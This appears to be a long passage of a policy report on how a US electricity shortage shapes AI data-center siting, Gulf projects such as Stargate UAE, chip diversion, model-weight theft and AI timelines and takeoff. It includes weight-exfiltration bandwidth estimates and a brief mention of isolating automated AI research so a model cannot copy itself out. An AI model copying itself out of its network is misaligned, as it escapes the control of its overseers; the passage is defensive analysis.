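State rules can change quickly, even for a site with cheap hydropower and an existing grid connection. Alcoa closed its Massena East smelter in New York in 2014, and NYDIG has mined Bitcoin there since 2018. NYDIG plans to convert the whole site into a data center of up to 635 MW. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul paused permits for data centers of 50 MW or more in July 2026. The order froze the Massena project, according to *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026).

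The town board still voted 3–2 in September to clear the way for the data center, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). In October Alcoa agreed to sell part of the site to a data center company for up to $315 million. Alcoa didn't name the buyer, but its chief executive had said in April that it was close to a deal with NYDIG, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026). The buyer seems to expect the state to lift the pause or grant an exception.

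## Moving frontier computing abroad and what it does to security

A developer that can't build quickly enough in the United States can try another country. American AI companies are already doing this, most ambitiously in the Persian Gulf. By the end of 2028, the Gulf sites will probably cover only two or three gigawatts of the power shortfall at American data centers, while putting chips and copies of valuable models in places the United States can't fully protect.

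### The Abu Dhabi campus

The largest project is a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. It will use nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The builder is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and brother of its president. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

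At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Warner (2026) reports in *Tested by war, Abu Dhabi charts its energy and water future* that Abu Dhabi has set aside almost $82 billion to expand its grid and make it greener over the next decade.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 23, 2026, lists no operating capacity. It projects 200 MW of IT power in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. Both dates are rough, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site is a year old and Epoch AI based the December date partly on a similar building in Ajman that is running more than a year late. In December 2025 the first phase was due in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed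 in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Despite a war, a December opening would be only a few months late.

The campus needs American chips, and Washington's conditions for supplying them have become much looser:

- **May 2025.** The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers. The two governments reserved the campus's computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies. The UAE could reportedly import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.
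- **November 2025.** The Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.
- **July 2026.** The department dropped the license requirement for G42, its affiliate Core42, the Emirati government and American companies operating in the country, as Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports. The government exemption covers the armed forces, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

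The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless the Commerce Department extends it, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

At about 2 kW per GB300, the 35,000 chips would have used 70 MW, about a third of the first phase. Even under the original deal, the UAE could have filled about 1 GW a year with its reported quota of 500,000 chips. Export rules are unlikely to delay the campus now, unless G42's exemption lapses.

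### Saudi Arabia, Norway and India

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, plans more than 6 GW of capacity, and in September it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). At Stargate UAE's projected cost of $37.9 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 MW, so Humain will need to borrow or raise far more. Nvidia has agreed to supply it with up to 600,000 chips, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. That many chips would be enough for about 1.2 GW. Saudi Arabia isn't in the favored export group that the UAE joined in July.

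Norway has hydropower, a cool climate and NATO membership. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a site near Narvik with Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. The site was to start at 230 MW and might later add 290 MW. Even at full size, it would be about a tenth as large as the Abu Dhabi campus.

India has more room to grow. Google announced a gigawatt-scale campus in Visakhapatnam in October 2025. But Indian projects can be slow. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study from the foreign policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, reports that the American company Colt opened a 100 MW data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

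### Why companies go

Cheap electricity doesn't explain the move to the Gulf. Industry there paid around $110 per megawatt-hour before the war, according to The Next Web. That is less than half the price in parts of Europe, but more than the $81 that American industry paid in 2024.

Speed is a better explanation, though the average difference is small. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States. In their financial model of a 100 MW American site, a year's delay costs about 5.5% of the site's lifetime value, so a two-month delay costs about 1%. OpenAI's sites show no speed advantage for the Gulf. The first 147 MW at Abilene took 13 months, while the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi will have taken about 18 months from land clearing if it opens in December.

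These averages leave out permits and planning before construction, where the Gulf may have its largest advantage. The power line for Oracle's project in Wisconsin was in review for a year. A government is unlikely to allow such a delay when its national security adviser controls the builder.

Developers also want investment from host countries. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) suggests that companies plan Gulf data centers partly to cultivate investors there. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold over $5 trillion. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East and explained why he had decided to seek some of it despite moral reservations.

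Gulf states have publicly promised much more than they are investing. CSIS puts Saudi, Qatari and Emirati commitments to US-linked technology at roughly $2.5 trillion, while Epoch AI estimates that the Gulf invests tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. Even at $90 billion a year, investing the promised sum would take about 28 years.

When the Commerce Department loosened export rules for the UAE in July, it cited Emirati support for American security interests, including in the war with Iran, according to *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Diplomacy and money can make a Gulf campus worth building even when building in Texas would be just as fast, so the campus is weak evidence that the United States has run out of electricity for AI.

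### How much this relieves the American limit

Morgan Stanley's cut in the US share of world computing, from 60% to 55%, gives a rough measure of the relief. If the 94 GW it expects American data centers to need by 2028, out of about 171 GW worldwide, already reflects the lower share:

- At 60%, the United States would have needed about 103 GW, so the cut moves roughly 9 GW abroad.
- The American shortfall is 32 GW instead of 41 GW, about a fifth smaller.
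- To eliminate the shortfall, the US share would have to fall to 36%.
- Other countries would then need to power 109 GW instead of 77 GW.

It is hard to see where the extra 32 GW would go. Stargate UAE and all of Humain's promised Nvidia chips would use about 2.2 GW of IT power, or a little under 3 GW with cooling and other overhead, which is less than a tenth of the shortfall. The three main Gulf hosts have announced targets totaling 8 to 10 GW, which would cover at most a third of the shortfall even if they finished everything by 2028. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, because its economies, workforces and power systems are too small.

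Europe has larger grids but takes longer to approve projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 34 months from approval to operation in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The European Union received 76 expressions of interest in its planned "AI gigafactories" in June 2025, and a year later nobody had started building one. 李 reports that Morgan Stanley sees slow European approvals and the risk of conflict in the Middle East as limits on how much computing can move abroad.

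Foreign sites also compete with American ones for some of the same equipment, such as turbines. Building abroad avoids the limits that permits, power lines and labor shortages put on American sites, but it doesn't relieve a worldwide shortage of turbines or chips.

### Stealing a model

A company that runs a model at a foreign site has to put the model weights there. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

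RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Days of work and $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, months and $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
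| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years and $1 billion |

RAND judged that companies could not reach level 5 in 2024 and would need help from national security agencies to do so. American sites are therefore also vulnerable to the best foreign spies, and many network attacks work equally well from anywhere.

Hosting data centers abroad mainly makes physical attacks easier. A foreign intelligence agency has to smuggle an agent into a Texas data center or recruit an employee there, but a host country's own agency can legally send inspectors, question staff or tap cables. A data center that meets level 4 against other attackers may not meet it against the host.

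Limiting the data that leaves a site helps against theft over the network, but only if the limits are tight. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and each produces 1,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token:

- The site's normal output is 3.2 gigabits per second, enough to carry the weights out in seven hours.
- A rack of 72 chips needs only 2.3 megabits per second, and at that rate copying the weights would take 13 months.
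- A thief who controlled 100 racks could do it in four days.

The operator therefore has to limit and watch each rack, since a limit on the whole site would achieve little. It also has to keep the weights encrypted in storage, because someone could carry out 10 terabytes on a few drives.

### Diverting chips

China can benefit from chips in a third country in two ways. A buyer can smuggle them into China, or keep them in place and rent them to a Chinese company. An inspector can detect smuggling by counting chips, particularly at a large campus, where whole racks would be missing. A count won't reveal rentals because the chips are still there, and the customer may be a shell company registered elsewhere.

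In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule to limit the renting of computing power. Data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China now need a license for their advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because of the risk of diversion, the rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The rule took effect while members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chip diversion in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

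The UAE has promised to check who its customers are. But each sale to G42 no longer requires a license application, so officials lose a regular chance to ask questions. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room to debate such licenses. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that G42 was getting this access despite reported concerns about diversion to China.

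### Pressure from the host

The UAE could gain influence over a data center's users without seizing the site, by delaying visas for engineers, cutting the power or demanding more computing for its own agencies. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, which would make OpenAI a tenant. OpenAI may also depend on the UAE for money. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

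The United States has leverage too. Seized chips would keep working for years, but the UAE would need American companies for spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. The UAE also has over $1 trillion of direct investment in the United States, some of which the US government could freeze. The UAE therefore seems unlikely to seize chips openly while relations are good. Quiet pressure is more likely because each demand could be too small to justify a confrontation.

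### Staff and suppliers

Thousands of people work on a large campus before the chips arrive, and some of them could hide listening devices or weaken the locks. Later, technicians have to enter the halls to replace broken parts. The UAE relies heavily on foreign workers, so an American company checking someone's background may need records from a government that won't share them. A supplier could also get in through power and cooling equipment that has remote controls.

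American sites face some of this risk, since the United States imports most of its large transformers. But at home a company can draw on American courts, police and security clearances. The war has made good staff harder to find in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some developers there have changed their in-person work rules because of safety concerns, and that employers may have to offer hazard pay.

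### What the war with Iran did

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026, and Iran attacked Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, its strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran justified the attacks by citing American support for the Gulf's AI industry, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry*.

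A data center is an easy target because it is large, can't move and depends on cooling equipment and power lines that are often outdoors. A drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars can shut down a site worth billions without hitting the chips. An attack like this destroys computing capacity but doesn't give the attacker the model, and the owner can keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that included a map and named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been attacked by Iran. Being near the base may give the site better air defenses, but the base is also a military target.

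The UAE is now revising its plans, six people told Reuters. The first gigawatt should go ahead with added protection, but the rest will probably be spread across the country instead of filling one 26-square-kilometer campus. Officials are considering underground halls, drone interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said work was progressing as planned. With enough fiber, the separate sites could still train one model together, but the UAE would have more places to defend.

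Insurance prices show how much a long war could cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose 19-fold after the fighting started, to $5 million per $100 million insured. If that is an annual price, insuring all $37.9 billion of Stargate UAE would cost $1.9 billion a year, which could consume most of the surplus a gigawatt site earns.

Their own scenarios assume insurance much cheaper than the reported peak price. In a short war, with a six-month delay and annual premiums of 0.5% of the investment, returns in the UAE fall 1.7% below those in the United States. With a year's delay and premiums of 1%, they fall 7.8% below. Insurance at the peak price would make the Gulf considerably less attractive than in either scenario.

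Epoch AI's April analysis expected the war to have little effect on AI outside the Gulf. The near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%, but it had little effect on American prices because American export terminals were already full and foreign buyers couldn't bid for more. Chip factories could also afford more expensive electricity, since TSMC's power bill was under 3% of its revenue in 2024. Epoch AI thought planned data centers in Europe and Asia were more exposed, because a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some of them.

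One view is that the Iran war's most important direct effect on AI might be a loss of Gulf investment, because oil exports pay for it. So far there is little sign of that. Emirati and Saudi projects were continuing in September, and OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Soliman (2026) had argued in May, in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, that the strikes did not mean the end of the region's ambitions. However, agreements and fundraising talks are easier to continue than construction, so the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus will be a better test.

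### Whether exports bind partners or give away an asset

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that a country that builds its AI industry on American chips will stay close to the United States, because it will need replacements every few years and its programmers will learn American software. The UAE has already agreed to cut its AI ties with China, which it might not have done if Washington had refused to sell. Supporters also fear that China would supply the chips if the United States did not.

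That last argument is weak for now, because China can't make enough advanced chips for itself. It would be much stronger if Huawei began delivering clusters of 100,000 chips or more to Gulf customers. The war also complicates the claim that these deals strengthen alliances. CSIS reports that Gulf governments are asking whether their alignment with Washington caused the threat they now face.

Critics answer that advanced computing is a strategic asset and shouldn't leave American protection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host most of it, partly because they think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide accidents and use AI for repression. This argument is strongest for the newest models and for sites that would hold a large share of a company's computing. One gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is about 2% of the world's current AI capacity, so losing it would hurt OpenAI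 far more than it would hurt the United States.

### Proposals in between

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies that would speed up approvals for each other's projects, do joint research on AI security and report incidents to common standards. The obvious difficulty is time, since Germany and South Korea take more than three years to bring a data center into operation. Canada and Finland do much better in the researchers' model, and both would offer higher returns than the United States if American projects took a year longer. An allies-only policy would have few drawbacks if such countries could open several gigawatts within about two years of approval. Otherwise, companies will keep asking to build in the Gulf.

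Another option is to allow inference abroad but keep training at home. OpenAI already runs some inference for the Abu Dhabi government on chips inside the UAE. Keeping training at home would protect unreleased models, training methods and experimental results, but not the models that run abroad, because inference needs the complete weights. The policy therefore makes most sense if companies' internal models are well ahead of the ones they sell, and if a stolen model goes out of date quickly.

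Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from inference, because generating attempts at problems looks like inference but uses a model still in training. If a rule let companies generate these attempts abroad, they would send out the weights the rule was meant to keep at home.

Governments could also attach security conditions to chip exports. A site might have to reach RAND's security level 4, let American inspectors count its chips and identify its customers, and let the model's owner control who enters the data halls. The Commerce Department could demand this when G42's exemption expires in April 2027. Conditions would look like the best option if independent teams tried and failed to break in and repeated inspections found every chip in place. Missing chips, hidden Chinese customers or a host that turned inspectors away would strengthen the case for using only allied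 sites.

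## What an electricity bottleneck would mean for AI timelines, takeoff and safety

Building data centers abroad will probably cover only a few gigawatts of the American power shortfall by the end of 2028, so the shortage could still slow AI development. The size of the slowdown depends mainly on whether the shortage delays new computing capacity once or keeps slowing its growth. A single delay of months would hardly change when AI reaches a given level. Halving the growth of computing capacity from 2028 would delay milestones expected soon afterwards by months and later ones by years, unless AI can by then improve its own software without more chips.

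### How much later the computing arrives

The time it takes to reach a larger amount of training compute is:

**years = log(increase in compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)**

The largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a tenfold increase takes about 1.7 years. Suppose a power shortage starts to matter in January 2028. It could take three forms:

- Every site opens six months late, but growth continues at the old pace.
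- Growth halves, so training compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling. A tenfold increase then takes 3.3 years.
- AI's power supply stops growing altogether. Developers keep replacing old chips, so compute still grows about 1.4-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes 6.8 years.

| Training compute, relative to January 2028 | On trend | Six-month delay | Halved growth | Hard cap on power |
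|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | August 2029 | 0.5 years later | 1.7 years later | 5.2 years later |
| 100 times | April 2031 | 0.5 years later | 3.3 years later | 10.4 years later |
| 1,000 times | December 2032 | 0.5 years later | 5.0 years later | 15.5 years later |

The delays at OpenAI's sites, from about four months to perhaps sixteen, look most like a one-time delay. But growth could fall toward half its present rate without any dramatic event. If the world kept adding 40 GW of AI capacity a year, as SemiAnalysis expects for 2028, total computing would grow only about 1.75-fold in 2030, even with better chips. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take over 60% longer than at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. SemiAnalysis, however, expects additions to rise sharply by 2030. A worldwide hard cap seems very unlikely and is useful mainly as an extreme case.

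Developers can keep their largest training runs growing quickly for a while by giving them a bigger share of their compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one to two years after growth in a developer's total compute starts to slow. OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. Raising that share to 50% would increase training compute fivefold, equal to about 14 months of growth at fourfold a year. But the extra compute would have to come from experiments, which developers need to find better algorithms.

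### Why capability may slip by less

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year, though other estimates go as high as a tenfold reduction. Using the first estimate, "effective compute," which is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, grows 12-fold a year.

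If current trends continue, training compute will reach ten times its January 2028 level in August 2029, and effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress, will have grown about 62-fold. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a capability that needs that much effective compute would arrive about 8 months late if compute growth halved, and about 15 months late under a hard cap on power. If algorithms slowed down in proportion to compute, the delays would be 20 months and five years.

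The answer is probably somewhere in between. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, so less compute means fewer ideas tested. Some improvements also help mainly in large runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless without more compute, so capability eventually stagnates if compute stops growing. They also point out that developers have looked for algorithms that suit ever larger runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With fixed compute, developers would have more reason to look for improvements that work at small scale, as university labs already do.

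### Published estimates of the delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how slower compute growth would affect a model's time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's paper on the metric, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend "somewhat" and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

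Whitfill and colleagues used two equations:

**time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)**

**rate of gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1 − β) × (experimental compute)^λ**

F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much running more experiments helps. In the long run, these equations make algorithmic efficiency grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates, so in this model their growth rates are proportional, and halving the growth rate of compute halves that of time horizons.

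They checked part of this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two open model families whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families fairly well. It implies that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown delays month-long tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. The result changes little if human researchers also contribute to algorithms, since halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%. The delays become much longer if each extra unit of compute helps less than the one before, for which there is weak evidence from the two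 model families. Week-long tasks are then delayed by seven years instead of two.

Time horizons have since grown much faster than the seven-month trend. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) puts their doubling time since 2024 at about three months. Yet growth in new AI computing capacity has slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, to 2.5-fold a year recently. Individual companies' research compute may have grown faster than that, but the mismatch suggests that capability follows compute less closely than the 2025 model assumes.

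Faster AI progress before a shortage also leaves less for the shortage to delay. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If growth halved in January 2028, the last six months of progress would take twelve, and the milestone would slip to the end of 2028. Under a hard cap, with capability strictly proportional to compute, it would slip to about the start of 2030.

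Epoch AI's article on lead times predicts a slowdown for a different reason, which is that investors are unlikely to commit trillions of dollars at once. They pay for one expansion, wait to see what it earns and then decide on the next. Each stage takes longer than the last, as developers move from buying chips to building data centers and eventually need new chip factories. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to lead times, which moves the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Spending doesn't show this slowdown yet. The estimate assumed growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

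### Whether AI could take off on the chips it has

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that AI might speed up its own development without more hardware. Tom Davidson makes the case for it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, better software lets a company run more and smarter AI researchers on the same chips. Those researchers improve the software again, and if each round makes the next one faster, progress accelerates with no new chips or power plants.

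The economists' objection is that research needs both thinking and experiments, and experiments need compute. They usually describe two such inputs with this formula:

**Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labor (human or AI) and α is the weight given to compute. The substitution parameter, ρ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are perfect substitutes when ρ is 1 and complements when it is below 0. If they are complements, a fixed amount of compute caps the pace of progress, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become.

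The table uses Davidson's value of one half for α and starts with one unit each of compute and labor. Labor then rises 1,000-fold, and the table shows what doubling the compute would add.

| ρ | Highest possible speedup with fixed compute | Speedup from 1,000 times the labor | Further gain from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times | 100% |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 5 times | 91% |
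| −0.2 | 32 times | 10 times | 73% |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 18 times | 58% |
| 0 | No limit | 32 times | 41% |
| 0.61 | No limit | 330 times | 1% |

If ρ is −0.4, even 1,000 times as many researchers would speed up progress at most fivefold, and doubling their compute would nearly double their pace. A cap on power would then greatly slow takeoff. If ρ is 0.61, the same cap would hardly matter, because the extra researchers could find ways to make progress without more experiments.

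The −0.4 figure comes from a study of labor and capital in American manufacturing that Epoch AI cited when making the objection. Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research, because they come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while a takeoff could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. And AI researchers routinely learn from smaller experiments, which have no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

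He also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so a company with fixed compute can run more of them. A skeptic can answer that the important experiments are nearly as large as the largest training runs, and that fixed compute allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of computing. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute would slow a takeoff only in its later stages. He estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

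### What AI companies' own choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other in AI research itself. They collected estimates of staff, wages, compute and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

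The answer depended on how they counted experiments. When they used raw compute, the two inputs were strong substitutes, with a ρ of about 0.61. When they counted how many experiments of near-frontier size a company could run, the two were close to perfect complements, and extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra compute. So the argument between Davidson and the economists depends largely on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models.

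The data can't settle that, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would mean OpenAI spent roughly nine times as much on research as on training. Whitfill and Wu warn that changes in this ratio could badly distort their near-frontier estimate in particular. Chan and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, still called the evidence on compute "mixed" in September 2026. Some newer models, including the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leave the question out.

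A takeoff also needs AI to contribute enough to research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points, which works out at 9% a point. The researchers think the staff probably overestimated the gain, but also that the figure is rising. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close to the 15% threshold.

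Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI research were fully automated and nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They base this on returns to research effort measured while compute was growing quickly, and those returns would be lower if a power shortage stopped that growth. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) nevertheless calls very rapid improvement after automation "quite plausible" and finds that the known bottlenecks aren't clearly strong enough to prevent it.

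A power cap wouldn't prevent companies from having a large automated workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's existing chips could do the work of at least two million researchers if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. But a cap would weaken a slower feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money to buy more chips. It would therefore do the most to slow a takeoff that depends on adding chips, and may do little to slow one driven by better software.

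### The overhang

Slowing AI down could also lead to a sudden jump in progress later. If companies keep buying chips during a power shortage, they could switch them all on at once when the power arrives. AI safety researchers call this an overhang.

The forecasts compared earlier give a rough idea of how much computing could jump if chips left unused for lack of power were later switched on. If chip sales stayed on trend, chips shipped from 2026 to 2028 would need 141 to 210 GW, but only 95 to 113 GW of capacity would open. Powering all the leftover chips at once would increase computing at the new sites by 25% to 120%. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that is equivalent to three to ten months of growth.

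A jump at the high end is hard to believe. It would take 115 GW of idle chips, costing about $4.6 trillion at Nvidia's current prices, and buyers would postpone their orders long before stockpiling that many. Stored chips also fall behind newer ones, so a developer that finally got power would rather install the latest. The idle stock didn't seem to be growing in late 2026 either.

Individual companies could see larger jumps. A new transmission line or gas permit can allow more than a gigawatt of computing to start running at once, which might double a smaller developer's capacity. If researchers also find methods during a shortage that work best in large training runs, the first large runs afterwards would benefit from several years of ideas.

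*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what happens when an AI developer catches up after a pause. The scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task, which takes 18 months at full speed. If the developer pauses for a year at the start while its compute keeps quadrupling annually, it then moves through the later milestones faster than it would have without the pause.

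This makes catastrophe about 5 percentage points less likely, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, because the developer spends less time operating each of the more dangerous models. A year's pause that begins after about month 13 makes catastrophe more likely, because the developer then waits with a dangerous model already running. These results assume that advancing quickly is no riskier, step for step, than advancing slowly. Gan acknowledges that if this is wrong, fast catch-up could add risk, which is the concern about an overhang. All the magnitudes come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including its estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

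### More time, and what people do with it

The main safety argument for a power shortage is that it would give researchers more time to learn about controlling current models before stronger ones arrive, and give governments more time to pass laws and hire people to enforce them. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up and would come too late if work on them began only after highly capable AI arrived. If growth in computing were halved, the amount expected by April 2031 would arrive in the second half of 2034, a delay of more than three years, which is long enough for most legislatures to act.

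But extra time helps only if people use it well. In Gan's model, a developer that does less capability research spends longer at every level of capability, including the dangerous ones. One set of rules cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute and extends the 18 months to 30. Those rules raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. Rules of this kind also move compute into safety research, so they lower the chance by 15 to 71 points if that research works, depending on the assumptions.

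A power shortage would not shift resources to safety research. Safety researchers need chips to test and study models, and they compete for them with the teams that train new models and serve customers. A company that is short of computing power and losing ground to a rival might well cut safety research first. The argument that a shortage would benefit safety is therefore stronger for work that takes years but little computing power, such as writing laws or training inspectors, than for experiments on frontier models.

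### Who gains from scarce power

A shortage would favor companies that already have powered sites. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Other factors contributed to that rise, but scarce grid connections would make it harder for newcomers to catch up. This would matter most in a software-driven takeoff, because the company that started with the most computing could pull ahead and its rivals couldn't respond by building more. Chan and colleagues worry that such a lead could weaken the checks that companies, states and branches of government place on each other.

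Companies that can't get power at home also have more reason to put models in places abroad where the models are easier to steal. Some security measures become harder at home too. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to run some automated AI research on isolated networks, so that a model can't copy itself out. This would be much harder for a company that has split its research among many sites, with long links between them, than for one with a single campus.

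A shortage also creates pressure to weaken other protections. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, and Epoch AI already expected them to be a smaller obstacle in the political climate of 2025. Communities near new gas plants would bear much of the harm from faster approval, as people in Memphis did when xAI installed turbines before it had permits. The same pressure could weaken rules about AI itself. Officials who believe the country is losing its lead because of slow power connections may resist a testing requirement that adds another month.

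That lead isn't large. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If a power shortage halved the leader's rate of progress for two years, the leader would fall a year behind its own trend, and a rival with plenty of electricity could use that time to catch up.

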